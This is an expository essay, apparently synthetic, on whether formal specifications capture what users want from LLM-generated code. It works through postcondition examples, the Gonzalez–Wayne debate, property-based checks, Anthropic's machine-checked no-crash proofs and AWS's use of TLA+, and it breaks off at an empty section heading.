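# Do formal specifications capture what users want, or only move the difficulty?

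## What a specification is, and where the user's meaning can be lost

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a form a machine can check. Engineers have written such specifications for decades, mostly for software in which a fault is very expensive, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating system kernels. Specifications now matter to many more people because language models write programs from a sentence or two of English, often for users who never read the code. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He uses "intent formalization" for the research programme that tries to close this gap by translating informal requests into checkable specifications.

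The request "remove duplicates from a list" can be read in two ways. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program might return [1,2,3,4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1,3,4], dropping the repeated number entirely. If each number identifies the customer who placed an order in a shop, a shopkeeper who wants a mailing list needs [1,2,3,4], and one who wants to know which customers ordered only once needs [1,3,4]. Both might type the same request. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) took the example from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises for testing code-writing models, where the intended answer is [1,3,4]. According to Lahiri, a language model will typically write code that keeps one copy of each number.

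Two lines of Python settle which reading the user wants. They form a postcondition, that is, a condition that must hold of the output when the program finishes. Here is the first line:

`assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)`

Every number in the output has to occur exactly once in the input. The list [1,2,3,4] fails, because 2 occurs twice in the input. An empty list passes, though, since it contains nothing that could break the rule. So another line has to demand the numbers that belong in the output:

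`assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)`

Together the lines rule out [1,2,3,4] and allow [1,3,4]. They also allow [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4], because neither line constrains the order of the output or how often an element is repeated.

### Contracts, tests, properties and proofs

A postcondition usually comes with a precondition, which states the inputs that the program has to handle. The two together make a contract. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2025), a reading for a software course, uses a function that looks up a value in an array. Its precondition may be that the value occurs in the array, and its postcondition that the function returns a position where the value stands. A caller who asks for a value that isn't there has broken the contract, and the function may then return anything. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, write the general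 form as a formula. For a program C, a precondition P and a postcondition Q:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds.

A test is much smaller, consisting of one input and its expected output, such as [1,2,3,2,4] and [1,3,4]. It still counts as a specification, since a program either passes or fails, but it is a partial one, meaning that it constrains only some of the behaviour the user cares about. Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), an issue of a newsletter on formal methods, gives the example of a function Max that should return the largest number in a list, with the test that Max([1,3,2]) equals 3. A program that returns the largest distance from zero passes this test, but on [-5,2] it returns 5 instead of 2.

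A property, by contrast, is a statement that has to hold for every input. For Max, it would be that the result belongs to the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. Even this leaves the empty list undecided. Programmers can check a property by having a tool generate many inputs and look for one that breaks it. They can also build the check into the program, for example with Python's `assert`, so that it runs every time the program does. Or they can look for a proof, which covers all inputs.

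A verifier does this last job by trying to prove that code meets its contract on every allowed input. Much recent research uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the code and the contract together, Dafny translates them into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove the formulas. For loops, the programmer also has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts, stays true after each pass, and implies the postcondition once the loop ends. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a correct program with a correct contract can fail to verify because its invariants are too weak.

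### A specification permits a set of programs

MIT's reading describes a space of all possible functions, in which each function is a point. A specification defines a region in that space, and a program lies either inside or outside it. Each added condition shrinks the region or leaves it unchanged.

In the duplicates example, suppose the input is [1,2,3,2,4]. With no conditions, a program may return any list. If every output number must occur exactly once in the input, only lists made up of 1s, 3s and 4s remain, including the empty list. Requiring all three numbers to be present removes the empty list and many others, but infinitely many remain, such as [1,1,3,4] and [1,1,1,3,4]. If the user also requires that no number appear twice in the output, six lists remain, one for each order of 1, 3 and 4. If the user also wants the original order, only [1,3,4] remains.

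Loosening a precondition, like tightening a postcondition, makes a specification stronger. On MIT's definition, one specification is stronger than another if the programs that satisfy it are a strict subset of those that satisfy the other. For example, fewer programs work for every value than work at least for the values in the array.

Code is one member of the set of programs a specification permits. This holds even where the specification allows exactly one output for each input. One program might find the numbers that appear only once by keeping a tally, and another by rereading the whole list for each number, which is far slower on long lists. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* uses this point to distinguish specifications from code. It describes a business person who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. The permitted programs include command-line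 scripts and phone apps, and programs that multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. If the person would be happy with any of them, the request was already sufficient, although it left nearly everything open. The essay does exclude a converter that also mines cryptocurrency, because nobody making a good-faith attempt would write one. That is reasonable, but it means that part of what the person wants is not written in the request.

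A specification can also be useful while it permits an enormous set of programs. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, mentions the borrow checker of the programming language Rust. The checker requires only that a program commit no memory errors, so a program that passes may do almost anything else.

### Too weak, too strong, vacuous, faithful

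How good a specification is depends on how the programs it permits compare with the programs the user would accept. Four terms describe the possible results of this comparison. The examples use the shopkeeper who wants a list of the customers with exactly one order, in any sequence.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | It admits behaviour that the user would reject | "Every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input": the empty list passes |
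| Too strong | It rejects behaviour that the user would accept | An added condition that the output be in increasing order: on [4,1,2,2] the correct answer [4,1] fails |
| Vacuous | It constrains nothing, so any program satisfies it | `assert True` |
| Faithful | It expresses what the request meant | "The output contains each number that occurs once in the input, one time, and nothing else" |

(Many papers use "sound" and "complete" here instead, but in opposite senses.)

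Specifications that are too weak often look finished. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list, paired with the postcondition that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this postcondition, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A specification can also have a reassuring name and still be too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) constructs a contract for finding the maximum of a list whose postcondition is named MaxCorrect but requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for [5,3,7] verifies.

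The opposite fault, rejecting correct programs, tends to come from trying to specify too much. Endres and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a postcondition for a function that replaces spaces with underscores, and any run of more than two spaces with a hyphen. GPT-4 tried to capture the whole task and, among other things, banned double underscores from the output. But a text with exactly two spaces in a row should produce a double underscore, so correct programs would fail. When asked to capture just one aspect of the task, GPT-4 wrote that the output contains no spaces, which is correct but partial.

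A precondition can also make a specification vacuous. If no input satisfies the precondition, the contract never applies and every program meets it. Nair and colleagues built such a case by hand. The postcondition accepted every right output in their tests and rejected every wrong one, but the precondition excluded all the inputs the user needed. Scores for postconditions can therefore miss this fault, though the example doesn't show how often models make it.

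A contract can also be wrong without being loose or tight overall. Amster and colleagues give an example in which a contract is meant to describe removing the first element of an array, but an indexing error makes it describe removing the last. The contract rejects the right answer, and code that drops the last element verifies against it.

A specification can allow several outputs without being faulty. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a contract "weak" if it allows more than one output for some input and "strong" if it allows exactly one for each. These definitions are useful because a tool can check them without knowing anything about the user. In one benchmark they found a contract for a function that computes how many rungs must be added to a ladder, and it required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps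 of at most 1, the right answer is 462, but a program that returns 0 also verifies. That contract is weak in their sense and also fails to capture what the user wants. A contract for looking up any position of a value in an array is weak in their sense too, but it is adequate for a user who needs only some position.

### Three places of loss

The user's meaning can be lost when the specification doesn't match what the user wants, when the code doesn't meet the specification, or when the assumptions don't hold in the real world. A proof covers only whether the code meets the specification.

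Formal verification is very good at checking code against a specification. A proof establishes that the postcondition holds for every input the precondition allows, not only for the inputs somebody thought to test. But the verifier receives only the specification and the code, not the user's request. Amster and colleagues' benchmark contains 182 pairs of a request and a Dafny contract that do not match, and the code verifies in every one. The pairs come from an earlier benchmark that required the code to verify, so the figure does not estimate how common such mismatches are, but it does show that a verifier gives no warning when they occur.

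There is no comparable check on the step from the user's intent to the specification, because the intent is not a formal object. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, and Lahiri notes that the user is the only oracle for specifications. Galois describes asking clients whether the specification should allow some behaviour, only to hear that they had never thought about that situation. In such cases the user has not yet formed the intent that the specification is supposed to capture. Experts can also leave requirements out. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, whose code was written to carry out each request exactly once, though its specification did not require this. When researchers disabled the part of the code that discards repeated requests, the program still verified.

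Even when the specification is faithful and the code is correct, a program can fail its user because a domain assumption is false. A domain assumption is a statement about the world or the platform that must be true for a correct program to serve its purpose. The shopkeeper who looks for one-time customers assumes that each customer has one customer number. If somebody has opened two accounts and ordered once from each, the program will list them twice as a one-time customer, exactly as specified. Assumptions about the platform can also be false. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but Silva and colleagues note that its formal description of the PowerPC processor put no limit on the width of a number stored inside an instruction. On the actual chip, that field has a fixed width. *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist* (2026), a conference talk on formal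 methods, treats the environment that a system assumes as something to examine separately from the specification and from the properties the system should have.

### Two views of what specifying achieves

The dispute over specifications is mainly about the step from what the user means to the written specification. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez makes the relocation argument, which holds that a document precise enough to yield a working program reliably must turn into code or something very like it. On this view, specifying only moves the difficulty, because the specification must be as precise as the program and is just as hard to get right.

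In Lahiri's partial-capture view, an incomplete specification can still shrink the intent gap, because a few checkable conditions where a request is most likely to be ambiguous rule out programs that the user does not want. Users can then add more conditions, up to a full contract and a proof, as far as their need for reliability justifies the effort.

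## Deciding whether a specification will be easier to get right than the code

The relocation argument has three premises:

1. Users who want to be sure of getting the right program need a specification that settles every behaviour they care about.
2. Settling every behaviour they care about takes about as many decisions as writing the program.
3. Making those decisions correctly is the hard part of programming, whatever notation one uses to write them down.

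If all three premises hold, a specification that guarantees the right program is about as hard to get right as the program, and specifying first only moves the difficulty. Nobody in the dispute lists the premises in this form, but each has a history, and critics of the argument reject different ones. Someone deciding whether to write a specification can ask which premises are true of their program.

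### From railway wages to OpenAI's Symphony

The idea that a specification takes as many decisions as the program goes back at least to 1979. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that proofs about programs would never earn the trust that mathematicians place in proofs of theorems. They compared specifications for textbook algorithms, which are short and tidy and stay the same for decades or centuries, with those for production software such as billing and ticketing systems, which are immense, often about as large as the systems themselves, and change daily or hourly. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French National Railroad, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. Whoever specifies or programs that payroll has to write down every rate.

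"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" points out that a request is informal and a program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step. But a programmer who skips the specification and writes code directly from the request takes the same step, so we can't use this point to decide whether the specification or the code is easier to get right.

De Millo and colleagues wrongly believed that nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough for real work. Engineers have since verified an operating system kernel and a C compiler. Leslie Lamport's *Letter to the Editor* (1979) appeared as a rebuttal of their paper, although he had written it to ask that published algorithms come with some argument that they work. He later wrote that De Millo and colleagues had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions about verification. Their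 observation about the size of specifications still holds, but by their own account it applies to production software and not to algorithms.

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987) is the best-known statement of the idea that the decisions are the hard part. Brooks distinguished the essential difficulties of software, which lie in working out what the parts of a program are and how they fit together, from the accidental ones, which lie in expressing the result in a programming language for a particular machine. He believed that the essential difficulties now took up most of the effort, so better notation could no longer help much. If working out a program takes 80 percent of the effort and writing it down takes 20 percent, better notation can save at most a fifth. It could cut the total effort to a tenth only if the writing made up at least nine-tenths of it. Brooks didn't expect proofs to change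 this, because much of the work of building a program is debugging the specification.

Brooks offered this as a belief, without measurements. His essential part also includes the algorithms, which a specification can leave out. The algorithm is nearly the whole design of a sorting routine, but almost none of the design of a payroll program, which is mostly pay rates. So even if Brooks is right about where the difficulty lies, a specification may need only part of the design, and how much depends on the program. He noted that tools for sorting, and some for solving differential equations, accepted a statement of the problem and supplied the method. But he thought these were exceptions, and agreed with the computer scientist David Parnas that people usually have to specify the method of solution instead of the problem.

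Gabriella Gonzalez's March 2026 essay on the blog *Haskell for all* applies the argument to coding agents, which are language models that write and run code with little supervision. Her test case is Symphony, an OpenAI program that reads a project's task list and assigns an agent to each open task. *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony as technically just one file, a specification called SPEC.md. The project's instructions suggest having a coding agent build Symphony from this file in a language the user chooses.

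Gonzalez found that much of the file was code in another form. It lists the fields of the data records with their types, and it contains pseudocode for the start-up routine. One section repeats the settings so that, as the file itself explains, a coding agent can implement them quickly. For the wait before retrying a failed task, it gives a formula in milliseconds:

min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum)

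With the default maximum of 300,000 milliseconds, the waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then 300 seconds each time after that. Gonzalez says the file is about one-sixth the size of the Elixir program that OpenAI published with it. A commenter in a discussion of the Haskell for all essay counted 3,388 lines in the file and 16,063 in the program, which is closer to one-fifth.

She then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony from the file in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which she had Claude fix. The program then ran without error messages, but when she gave it the sample task of creating an empty code repository, the agent it started kept running and made no progress. She takes this as support for the relocation argument. She also warns that companies adopt specifications to deliver sooner, and that people in a hurry write careless ones.

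The file Gonzalez examined is better evidence than the failed build, because it shows that OpenAI's engineers ended up writing formulas and pseudocode when they wanted to describe a problem. The build was a single attempt with one agent in a less common language, and it may have failed because the specification had gaps or because the agent didn't follow it. Gonzalez answers the complaint about Haskell by arguing that an agent that struggles with the language cannot generalise reliably beyond its training data. She may be right, but that would be a fault in the agent. Her other example is YAML, a format often used for configuration files. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with a set of tests, yet she reports that the vast majority of programs that read YAML do not fully conform to it. This shows how hard it is to make code meet a specification, whereas the relocation argument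 is about how hard it is to write one.

### Decisions that the user would leave to anyone

Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, argues that a sufficient specification need not take as many decisions as the program. In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, he calls a specification sufficient if its author would be satisfied with any program it permits. The specification's author therefore has to settle a question only if some possible answers would be unacceptable, while a programmer also has to settle the questions to which the user would accept any answer.

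The Phoenix Architecture's *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (2026), an essay on the dispute between Gonzalez and Wayne, describes how much even a detailed specification can leave open. A company could specify everything that users of an online service can observe, including error messages, response times and the order in which the service handles requests. Two teams could still build the service in different languages on different databases, with almost no code in common.

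But Wayne makes it look too easy to know that a specification is sufficient. In his example of the miles-to-kilometres converter, the business person adds that it should be a textbox on a website, and may be happy with whatever program the agent produces. If so, Wayne concludes, the request was sufficient. By his own definition, though, a specification is sufficient only if every program it permits would satisfy the person, who has seen only one. Another agent given the same request may make other choices. The Phoenix Architecture's essay observes that an agent can fill in thousands of unspecified details within seconds, most of which nobody will inspect. Wayne's reply defeats the relocation argument only where the user can tell beforehand which open decisions are harmless.

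### Easier than proving is not easier than coding

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects language models to make formal verification common, because they are getting good at writing proofs and a proof checker rejects any incorrect proof. He expects the challenge to move to defining the specification correctly. He counts this as progress because writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand," though this compares specifications with proofs rather than with code.

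The argument that formal specifications only move the difficulty compares specifications with code, so showing that a specification is easier than a proof does not answer it. Proofs are so long that a specification can be much easier than a proof and still be no easier than the code. Kleppmann cites a rate of 23 lines of proof per line of code for seL4, a verified operating system kernel. At that rate, a 100-line routine would need about 2,300 lines of proof. A 300-line specification would be far shorter than that proof but three times as long as the routine.

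Kleppmann's point shows that moving a difficulty can be worthwhile. A team that verifies its software by hand has to write the code, the specification and the proof. If language models write the code and the proof, the team only has to write the specification, so its total work falls even if the specification is as hard as ever. For a team that would never have written a proof, however, the alternative to writing a specification is writing the code, or reading code that a model has written. Kleppmann would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it, but he doesn't claim that the specification is easier to get right than the code.

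He also hopes that people will stop looking at generated code, as they already have with compiler-generated machine code. This would strengthen the relocation argument. If nobody reads the code, the specification has to contain everything the user cares about, because nothing else will catch omissions.

### A factoring routine and a shop's discounts

Finding an answer can be much harder than checking one. Take a routine that splits a number n into two smaller factors, a and b, where n is known not to be prime. This is its postcondition:

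`assert a > 1 and b > 1 and a * b == n`

For n = 8051, a routine might return 83 and 97, and a single multiplication confirms the answer. A simple way to find the factors is to try 2, 3, 4 and so on until a number divides n without remainder:

```
def split(n):
    a = 2
    while n % a != 0:
        a = a + 1
    return a, n // a
```

Factoring 8051 by trying each divisor from 2 upward takes 82 divisions. For a number with two prime factors of 300 digits each, this method would never finish in practice, though a laptop could multiply the two factors in an instant. Programs that use faster methods can run to thousands of lines, but their postcondition is the same single line.

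A short specification can still be wrong. Suppose a factoring program must return two numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is the input. Without the condition that both exceed 1, the program could return 1 and 8051 for 8051. If the user wants prime factors, the specification is too weak, since it accepts 6 and 10 for 60. But it has few places to check for mistakes, and someone who knows nothing about factoring methods can check them.

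A specification is not harder to write just because it is hard to prove that code meets it. In the discussion of Gonzalez's essay, one commenter offered prime numbers as an example of something easier to check than to generate. Others replied that checking one output is not the same as checking the algorithm, and that proving an algorithm always produces primes may be harder than writing it. They are right about proofs, but a program can also check its output each time it runs. A factoring routine, for example, can multiply the two factors it finds and report an error if the product is wrong, so that no caller receives wrong factors. The caller may still wait forever, because the postcondition does not require the routine to finish.

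Now take a shop that wants a program to work out the discount on each item. The owner explains the rules:

- Members get 10 percent off.
- Orders of 100 euros or more get 5 percent off, and members with such an order get 12 percent in total.
- Items on sale get no further discount, except that members get 10 percent off them in the month of their birthday.
- Gift cards never get a discount.

The program is short:

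```
def discount(gift_card, sale, member, birthday, total):
    if gift_card: return 0
    if sale: return 10 if member and birthday else 0
    if member: return 12 if total >= 100 else 10
    return 5 if total >= 100 else 0
```

A full specification has to give the right discount for each situation. It could be a table:

| Item | Customer and order | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Gift card | Any | 0% |
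| On sale | Member in birthday month | 10% |
| On sale | Anyone else | 0% |
| Other | Member, order of 100 euros or more | 12% |
| Other | Member, smaller order | 10% |
| Other | Non-member, order of 100 euros or more | 5% |
| Other | Non-member, smaller order | 0% |

The table has seven rows, one for each of the code's seven possible results. If the shop ever puts gift cards on sale, the table will also need an instruction to use the first matching row, which is how the code already works.

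Another commenter in the same discussion defended specifications by arguing that conditions are easy to combine, because one can demand all of them and the worst outcome is that no program satisfies them all. Rules with exceptions lead to that outcome immediately. "Members get 10 percent off" and "sale items get no discount" contradict each other whenever a member buys a sale item. The owner has to decide which rule takes precedence, and that work is the same for the table and for the code.

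The difficult questions are also the same for the table and the code. Suppose a non-member buys books for 80 euros and a gift card for 20. If the gift card counts towards the 100 euros needed for the discount, the books cost 76 euros. Otherwise they cost 80. Neither the table nor the code settles this, and the owner may never have thought about it. The relocation argument is strongest here, because writing the table first neither removes the question nor makes it easier to notice.

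The table does have one advantage, which is that the owner can read it and correct a wrong number without knowing any Python. Wayne observes that it seems impossible to get non-programmers to write formal languages successfully, so the choice of notation matters more for this owner than Brooks's arithmetic suggests, though it may be unimportant for an experienced programmer. For a programmer, code can even have the advantage. The Phoenix Architecture's essay suggests that, for a financial calculation with many special cases, ten lines of code may express the meaning more faithfully than two pages of English.

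### Three questions to ask beforehand

A specification for factoring can omit the method that makes the code long or difficult, but a specification for the discounts has to repeat the rules that make the code long or difficult. A reader can tell which case applies by asking three questions before writing anything.

One can estimate how much shorter a specification would be than the code by asking how many of the program's lines would record something the user has decided, rather than how to compute it. The difference also depends on how fast the program has to be. Factoring by trial division takes a few lines, so a one-line specification saves little until the numbers are large enough to need a longer, faster algorithm. The definition of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, can run as a program without change, but it needs about 40 billion function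 calls to compute the fiftieth number, whereas a loop needs 49 additions. The definition is a good specification for the loop even though it is also code.

The specification of JavaScript, the language that runs in web browsers, is a large-scale example. A commenter who appears to have worked on it says that it resembles code most of the time, and that two projects have had some success in deriving a working interpreter from it. It is still simpler than the programs browsers use to run JavaScript, because it leaves out some of the hardest parts, such as how to reclaim unused memory. It describes a table of keys and values as a plain list, and separately requires that looking up a key be faster than reading through the list.

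Length is only a rough guide to whether a specification will be easier to get right than the code. A third commenter wrote a detailed specification for a project and had an agent build from it. After some tidying, the code came out shorter than the specification. He still thought the specification had saved him time, because it kept him from building the wrong thing.

**Which decisions would the specification leave open, and would the user accept any answer to them?** One way to find the open decisions is to imagine two competent programmers working from the same specification and list where their programs would differ. For the factoring routine, the programs might return the factors in a different order, which is harmless, or run at very different speeds, which may matter. For the discounts, nearly every difference changes what a customer pays.

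Symphony's specification leaves open some decisions that may matter to users and others that few will care about. The part that Kotliarskyi and colleagues print leaves the design of the dashboard to whoever builds the program, and few users will mind how that turns out. It also lets the builders decide whether an agent must ask for approval before it acts and how tightly the program confines it, as long as they document their choice. A user who receives a version without approvals may mind a great deal. In contrast, the specification gives an exact formula for how long to wait between retries, although one of its goals already says that the program should recover from temporary failures by waiting longer after each one. For a user who is happy with any reasonable waiting times, that goal is enough and the formula is unnecessary.

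The Phoenix Architecture's essay gives a hypothetical example of a database query with an odd instruction about which index to use. Somebody added the instruction years earlier because the query was extremely slow without it, but an agent rewriting the program might reasonably remove it and make the query slow again. The essay proposes a useful question for such cases: would this information have to survive if the program were thrown away and rewritten? The instruction wouldn't, but the requirement that 95 percent of these queries finish within 100 milliseconds would.

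**Can somebody check an answer against the specification without knowing the algorithm?** Anyone who can multiply can check a factorization. But checking that a member with a 100-euro order should pay 88 euros means finding the right row of the discount table, which requires going through the same conditions as the program. A checker who misunderstands a rule will approve a program that contains the same misunderstanding.

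| | Factoring routine | Discount rules | Symphony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the specification | One line, against anything from five lines to thousands | Seven rows, against five lines | A sixth to a fifth of the code |
| Left open | The method, its speed and the order of the factors | Almost nothing that affects a price | The dashboard, but also approvals and confinement |
| Can one check without the algorithm? | Yes, by multiplying | No, one has to apply the rules again | For some requirements |

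If all three answers are favourable, a full specification is worth writing and will probably be easier to get right than the code. If all three are unfavourable, the user would do better to read the code, or a table that corresponds to it, and specify a few properties at most.

Many programs contain parts of both kinds, so it makes sense to ask the questions about each part separately. Suppose the shop also issues vouchers, some of which cannot be combined, and wants the program to find the best combination for each customer. A specification of the rules for combining vouchers would be as long as the code for them. The search has a short specification, which is that no other permitted combination gives a lower price. With ten vouchers there are at most 1,024 combinations, so a slow program that tries them all can check the fast program's answer.

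### Full specifications and partial ones

For full specifications of software that consists mostly of rules, the argument that they only move the difficulty is largely correct. A complete specification of a payroll, a tax form or the shop's discounts can't be much shorter than the rules themselves, and the rules are what people get wrong. Such a specification also takes work to maintain. If the shop changes its rates every month, somebody has to update both the table and the code. The Phoenix Architecture's essay argues that a team that reproduces every decision in another form has written two codebases and called one of them a specification. Its author hopes that agents will keep the two consistent while people decide which facts should count as requirements, but he admits that he hasn't yet seen a substantial production system that works this way.

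The argument depends on a specification having to settle everything the user cares about, so it does not apply to partial specifications. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* distinguishes full verification from partial verification, which covers only a subset of the specification. Pavel Panchekha, who specifies the layout of web pages in formal logic, thinks that most programs have many specifications at different levels and that a single specification for a whole program is an unusual special case.

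A partial specification can be useful even when a detailed description already exists. Symphony is supposed to give each task an isolated workspace. Under its specification, the folder's name is the task's identifier with every character other than letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens replaced by an underscore. Tasks called ABC/123 and ABC_123 would therefore get the same folder. This shouldn't happen with the task tracker Symphony currently uses, which has identifiers like ABC-123, but it could with another tracker. The requirement that two different tasks never share a folder is shorter than the naming rule and exposes the fault in it.

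The shop's owner could do something similar without writing the table. Here are three properties that the discounts should have:

- Nobody pays more than the full price.
- Gift cards cost the full price.
- A member never pays more than a non-member for the same basket.

Suppose the programmer types 2 instead of 12. A member with a 100-euro order then pays 98 euros while a non-member pays 95, which violates the third property. If the programmer adds the two discounts and writes 15, the member pays 85 euros instead of 88, and all three properties still hold. The owner could catch this mistake with a fourth property, that no discount exceeds 12 percent, but that property repeats one of the rates and has to change whenever the rate does. As the owner adds properties to catch more mistakes, the specification gets closer to the full table.

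A property can also state an expectation that is in neither the table nor the code. For example, the owner may well expect that a larger order never costs less than a smaller one. Under the rules above, a non-member buying ordinary items pays 99 euros for a 99-euro order but 95 euros for a 100-euro order. The code matches the table, so the property fails because of the owner's rules. The owner now has to decide whether to change the rules or accept that customers will add a one-euro item to save four euros.

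## Choosing how much to specify

Anyone who requires that a larger order never cost less than a smaller one has to know something about the shop. Some useful properties need no such knowledge, while a complete specification needs far more of it. In order of how much of the user's intent they have to capture, the options are:

- properties that people want of almost any program, such as that it does not crash or corrupt memory
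- rules that one particular program must never break, such as that the stock of an item never falls below zero
- a model of the design, which describes the steps a system takes but leaves out the code
- a full functional specification, which covers the behaviour on every allowed input

### Properties of almost any program

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, produced in October 2026 about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz testing open-source software. A fuzz test runs code on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything goes wrong. Unlike a proof, it can never cover every possible input, since there are about 4.3 billion inputs of four bytes alone.

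The team took its specifications from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 for each of the 239 entry points.

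Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, reports hundreds of them. One was a counter in a decompression routine that could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of working memory, which few fuzz tests would try. Claude repaired bugs and verified the repaired versions, so the guarantee for those libraries doesn't cover the old versions that users may still be running.

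Each proof also covers only one entry point, not the whole library, and treats the program as running in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. It relies on models of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design. Most laptops have other processors, so the compiled library on a laptop is strictly a different program from the one in the proof. Claude also failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those. Rocq checked Claude's reasoning, so readers don't have to trust it, but they do have to trust the models of the processor and the operating system.

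These properties require almost no knowledge of what a particular user wants. For example, a decompression library should not write outside its memory, whoever uses it. For the same reason, the properties do little to close the intent gap. A decompressor that reads a file, does nothing and exits normally satisfies them, as do programs for either reading of "remove duplicates from a list". Assertions are a partial exception. If a fuzz test includes an assertion that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, a proof that no assertion fails also proves that property.

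### Rules that the program must never break

Programs can do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the software's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A tool therefore needs the relevant rule to find such a bug.

Suppose the shop runs this function for every order:

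```
def buy(item):
    n = stock[item]
    if n > 0:
        stock[item] = n - 1
        ship(item)
```

The owner's rule is that the stock never falls below zero, and the function obeys it. But suppose the shop has one unit left and two customers order it at the same moment, on two servers. Both servers read 1, then both store 0 and ship the unit. The recorded stock never falls below zero, yet the shop has sold the same unit twice. The rule is too weak, and a better one is that the shop never ships more units than it has received.

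A rule that the stock count never goes below zero would be too strong for a shop that accepts orders before a delivery arrives, because the shop may use a negative count to record how many units it owes. Choosing such rules therefore takes somebody who knows the business, though that person need not read code. The rules also leave a lot out, since a program that refuses every order would satisfy this one.

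Even domain experts can't always guess such a rule from outside. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer rules from documentation and function names. The agent reported that a calendar function sometimes gave a date for Easter that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intentional, because the function also handles the Julian calendar. The researchers concluded that when code rests on an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

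A rule can stay short while the design around it grows complicated. Category Labs, a blockchain company, wanted to be sure that any transaction its network accepts can still pay its fee when the network executes it. The design makes accounts keep a reserve, then lets some accounts spend from it, depending on their recent activity. The rule is one sentence long and includes none of these details. Proving by hand that a model of the design satisfies the rule took four person-weeks in July 2025. The company now guesses that coding agents could do more than 95 percent of such a proof.

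### A model of the design

A tester who places one order at a time will never see the shop sell a unit twice. A model of the design can expose the fault before anyone writes the function. The model needs only the stock, the number each server has read, and two steps for each server. The server first reads the stock. If the number was above zero, it then stores that number minus one and ships the unit.

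Two servers can interleave these steps in six orders. In two of them, one server finishes before the other starts, and the shop ships one unit. In the other four, both servers read before either stores, and the shop ships two. A model checker, which works through the states a model can reach, would find one of the four and print its steps. With ten servers there are about 2.4 quadrillion orders. Model checkers save work by merging orders that lead to the same state, but engineers still usually check small configurations and hope any fault shows up there.

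This is an example of a lightweight formal method, an approach Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing argued for in 1996. They thought engineers would get more benefit at less cost by modelling only part of a system, in a notation simple enough for automatic analysis, and by looking for errors instead of trying to prove there are none.

Engineers at Amazon Web Services have worked this way since 2011, mostly using the specification language TLA+. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how they applied it to difficult design problems in critical systems. The TLA+ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* lists the article's key insights, including that formal methods find design bugs that the engineers could not find with any other technique they knew. In their best-known example, the model checker found a data-loss bug in DynamoDB, Amazon's database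 service, that took 35 steps to reproduce and that reviews and testing had missed. Engineers new to TLA+ needed two to three weeks to get useful results.

The model is also useful after the design is finished. Wadler (2019), in a blog post, quotes the engineers' view that a major benefit is being able to check quickly whether even a deep change is safe. AWS had used TLA+ in dozens of projects by 2023, according to slides by Schwiderski-Grosche (2023). All of this comes from AWS itself, and nobody there compared teams that used TLA+ with teams that didn't, so there is better evidence on whether the method finds serious bugs than on whether it saves money.

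A programmer can implement a correct design wrongly. The team behind S3, Amazon's file storage service, tried to close this gap between design and code by putting the model next to the code. Brooker and Desai's later *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes TLA+ as central to the approach of the 2015 article, but also covers semi-formal methods.

### Amazon's model inside the code

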